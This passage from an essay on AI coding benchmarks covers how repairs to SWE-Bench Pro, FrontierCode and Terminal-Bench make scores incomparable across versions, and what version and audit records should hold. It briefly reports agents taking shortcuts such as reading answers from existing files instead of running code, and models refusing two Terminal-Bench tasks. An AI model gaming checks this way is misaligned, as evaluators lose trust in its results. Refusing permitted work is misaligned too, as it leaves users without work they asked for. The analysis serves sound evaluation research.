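The best system on V2, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, resolves 99.4% of the tasks and fails four. Flaws in the original benchmark must therefore have caused many of the failures on it, although newer models are also better.

Comparing the same model on both versions helps separate these explanations. Let $K$ be the tasks that the team kept and $D$ the ones it discarded, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be a model's scores on the old and new versions. The rise in its score has two parts:

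$$s_2(K) - s_1(K \cup D) = \underbrace{s_1(K) - s_1(K \cup D)}_{\text{discarding tasks}} + \underbrace{s_2(K) - s_1(K)}_{\text{everything else}} .$$

Morph lists a developer-reported score of 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the original benchmark, which means the model passed about 472 tasks. It scores 95.5% on V2. Even if the team kept all 472 of the tasks it passed, its old score on the kept tasks would be 73.5%. Discarding tasks can therefore explain at most 9 points of the 31-point increase. The remaining 22 or more come from the repairs, different settings in the two evaluations, and chance.

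The repairs probably account for most of the 22 points. Dan and colleagues report on 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration they tried had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Memorised solutions can't easily explain the rise, because a model has memorised the same solutions whichever version it is tested on. Memorisation could still be raising both scores, since the public fixes are older than the models. The 99.4% is good evidence that strong models can do these tasks when the instructions and grading are sound, but weaker evidence that they could do equally well on unfamiliar code.

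Dan and colleagues selected a Hard split of 51 tasks to restore some separation between systems. At least two of five model families had failed each of 54 tasks, and experts then removed three of these. The last column of the table covers the V2 tasks outside the Hard split and is calculated from the published scores.

| System | All 642 | Hard 51 | Other 591 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
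| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% | 90.2% |

Only the Hard split clearly separates Gemini 3.8 Flash from GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't rank the top four systems, whose scores on it differ by at most five tasks. It also reverses the order of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, so the choice between those two depends on whether a user cares more about typical tasks or difficult ones.

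Some of these 51 tasks may have been selected because models failed on poor instructions, and they may not be hard once the instructions are clear. The final review changed the instructions of 39 of them after the team had chosen them, while only about a quarter of all V2 tasks have an edited instruction.

### Whether the repair favours the models that found the faults

The failure audit used only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and Claude Opus 5 now leads the ranking. A hypothetical pair of tasks shows how this could be unfair to models outside the audit. Both instructions leave open whether a function should return an empty list or no value when it finds no results. In the first task, the test requires an empty list, Claude returns no value, and the audit flags the failure. An engineer clarifies the instruction, and every model benefits. In the second task, the test requires no value, so Claude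 passes. Gemini returns an empty list and fails, but nobody investigates because Gemini wasn't in the audit.

Several facts limit how large this bias can be. The failure audit added only 39 tasks to those the artifact audit had already flagged, and the engineers judged each flag by the text and the tests, regardless of which model had failed. The final review covered every task. The ranking doesn't fit a strong bias either, since GPT-5.6 Sol comes sixth, behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which the failure audit didn't use.

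Dan and colleagues also point out that each of the 642 tasks is solved by at least one leading system. This shows that no task is impossible, but it does not answer the objection. Claude solves the second invented task, for example, and that task is still unfair to Gemini.

The artifact audit should catch such tasks because it doesn't depend on any model's failures, but it found only 15 of the 54 tasks that the failure audit flagged. If it is equally poor at finding faults that affect only other models, most of those faults were left for the final review to catch. Dan and colleagues don't report how many that review missed.

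Reading the failures of models that were not in the audit would test for this bias directly. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 33 tasks and Inkling failed 65. The team has published Inkling's complete runs from a separate comparison of scaffolds, so outsiders can already check how many of its rejected patches were reasonable. Unless they find many, the bias is probably too small to matter for large gaps in the ranking, though it could matter for gaps of a point or two.

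### Why scores from two versions do not form a trend

The best published score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3% in July 2026 and 99.4% in October. Much of the rise is due to the benchmark's repair, so a chart that joined these two points would overstate how much models improved in those three months.

A new version can also make models look worse. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers write its tasks and grading criteria, and a solution that fails a "blocking" criterion scores zero. Cognition scored the same eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 for *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

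| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

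Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than SWE-2 on both version 1.1 and version 2.0. But SWE-2's 50.0% on version 1.1 is higher than Opus's 45.5% on version 2.0, so comparing scores across versions would wrongly suggest that SWE-2 is the better model.

No simple correction fixes this, because the drop ranges from 9.1 to 26.5 points. A straight line fitted to the eight pairs does better, but it predicts about 32% for SWE-2, which scored 23.9%. It also predicts a negative version 2.0 score for any model below 37% on version 1.1, so it cannot be used for weaker models.

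The comparison also can't show why the scores fell, because Cognition changed several things at once. Version 2.0 draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Some models may also have adapted to the older version.

To compare scores across two versions of a benchmark, an evaluator uses the same method as for monthly task sets, running several systems of different strength on both versions with the same scaffold, effort setting and time limit. If only the verifier has changed, the evaluator can regrade saved patches instead, which takes much less compute. A changed instruction requires new runs, since the model might have written a different patch in response to it.

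The Terminal-Bench team, for example, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1 in May 2026. *Benchmarks as Software*, a case study of that repair, compares 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Old rankings on version 2.0 can therefore be trusted more than old scores. Among the agents shown in the release announcement, Terminal-Bench (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points.

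The 61 unchanged tasks can serve as anchors for comparing the two versions. If a system's score on them differs, the cause must be chance or a change in the evaluation setup.

### What a version record should hold

A version number helps only if readers can find out what it stands for. The record behind it needs at least six parts.

| Part | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
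| Tasks | Each one added, edited or removed, and why | Readers mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the models |
| Images | The content digest of each image | A rebuilt image changes a grade |
| Verifier | Test lists, scripts and parser | The same patch gets a different grade |
| Harness | Scaffold, effort setting and resource limits | A better setup looks like a better model |
| Network policy | What the agent and the verifier can each reach | A looked-up fix counts as skill |
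| Grades | Every system's result on every task | Nobody can recalculate old scores after a repair |

The harness can matter as much as the tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2, with the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. Giving the agents more time closed the gap.

Epoch AI keeps a good record of this kind on its SWE-bench Verified page. Epoch changed its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and called the result version 2.0.0. Scores improved significantly, so Epoch re-ran key models and left older results out of its default graph. Three smaller updates followed, each with a date and a note that Epoch did not expect the change to affect existing scores.

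Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. It would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard by 0.1 points. Similarly, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

The Terminal-Bench team keeps a change log for each task. For version 4.0, it removed eight tasks and gave the reasons: two were saturated, two had public solutions, models refused to do two, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team counts a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Removing such tasks lowers every strong model's score, so a reader who didn't know about the removal might think the models had got worse.

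SWE-Bench Pro shows how easily benchmark versions get mixed up. In October 2026, the best reported score was 61.5% on Scale AI's own leaderboard, 89.9% in Morph's list of developers' figures, and 99.4% in the V2 paper. Scale AI's leaderboard still covered the original 731 tasks, and it mixed runs limited to 50 turns with runs limited to 250. Morph warns that the benchmark's usual download command now returns the 642 V2 tasks, so an evaluator who reruns an old script without specifying the first version will run V2 instead.

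Dan and colleagues published their exact harness settings and every system's grade on each V2 task. Anyone who finds a broken task in V2 can remove it and recalculate all the scores without rerunning any model.

### Maintaining a benchmark after saturation

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a saturated benchmark can still be worth maintaining. The paper criticises the habit of replacing each saturated benchmark with a harder one, which it calls "retire-and-replace". Its case study is CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce results from scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, but no instructions for setting up the software.

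After a system came close to a perfect score, the researchers searched agents' transcripts for problems. They found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file without running the paper's code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these faults. If the benchmark's owners had retired it as soon as scores levelled off, the faults might have gone unnoticed.

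The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, bringing version 1.1 to 39 tasks. The repaired benchmark was still saturated, with the best agent scoring 100% and several others 97.4%. A second set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original did not cover, was saturated too.

Version 1.1 could still measure other things:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
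- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in one called CORE-Agent.
- **Self-assessment.** In repeated runs, agents succeeded 93% of the time but on average gave themselves a 32.1% chance of being right.

The researchers also tested whether agents help people. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, using an agent in half of the 50 sessions. Sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long, even though five of those sessions stopped at the three-hour limit. This result is useful because accuracy scores can't show whether agents save people time. However, the only participants were five of the study's own researchers, and nobody checked whether the results they obtained were correct.

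Dan and colleagues make a similar case for V2. Kimi K3's scores in two scaffolds differed by only 1.5 points, but it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one and 1.3 million in the other. The benchmark can also serve as a regression test. If a new version of a coding product fails a task that all recent systems solve, its developers should find out why.

These arguments support keeping a saturated benchmark, but not for its original purpose. OpenAI wanted to track how quickly its most capable models were improving, and cost data from a test they nearly always pass doesn't measure that, so it still needed harder tasks. Users choosing among cheaper models can keep using the old tasks as long as someone keeps repairing them.

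### An audit record for every leaderboard

A version record describes what an evaluator ran, but it need not mention what is wrong with the benchmark. Ganhotra proposes a rule to fill this gap: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score should come with:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the evaluator did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
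- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. The people who rely on scores often know little about how evaluators produce them. In one example, an engineering director sees a model's "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it, unaware that some tasks may have been in the model's training data.

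Neither of OpenAI's audits would fully satisfy this rule. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each task. Without those labels, other developers couldn't remove the broken tasks and recalculate their scores. Researchers also can't compare the audits task by task. OpenAI's agent-assisted review confirmed 200 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and the last two audits by Dan and colleagues also flagged 200, but researchers can't tell how many tasks are on both lists.

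Publishing the labels has two drawbacks. If a published note reveals that a test requires the function name `get_annotation`, future models gain the missing detail and may pass the task for the wrong reason. Reviewers also disagree, as OpenAI's two reviews did, so a single list of "clean" tasks would look more certain than it is. An auditor could mostly avoid the first problem by publishing only each task's identifier and type of fault, and address the second by including every reviewer's verdict. Anyone could then recalculate a score under a strict or a lenient standard.
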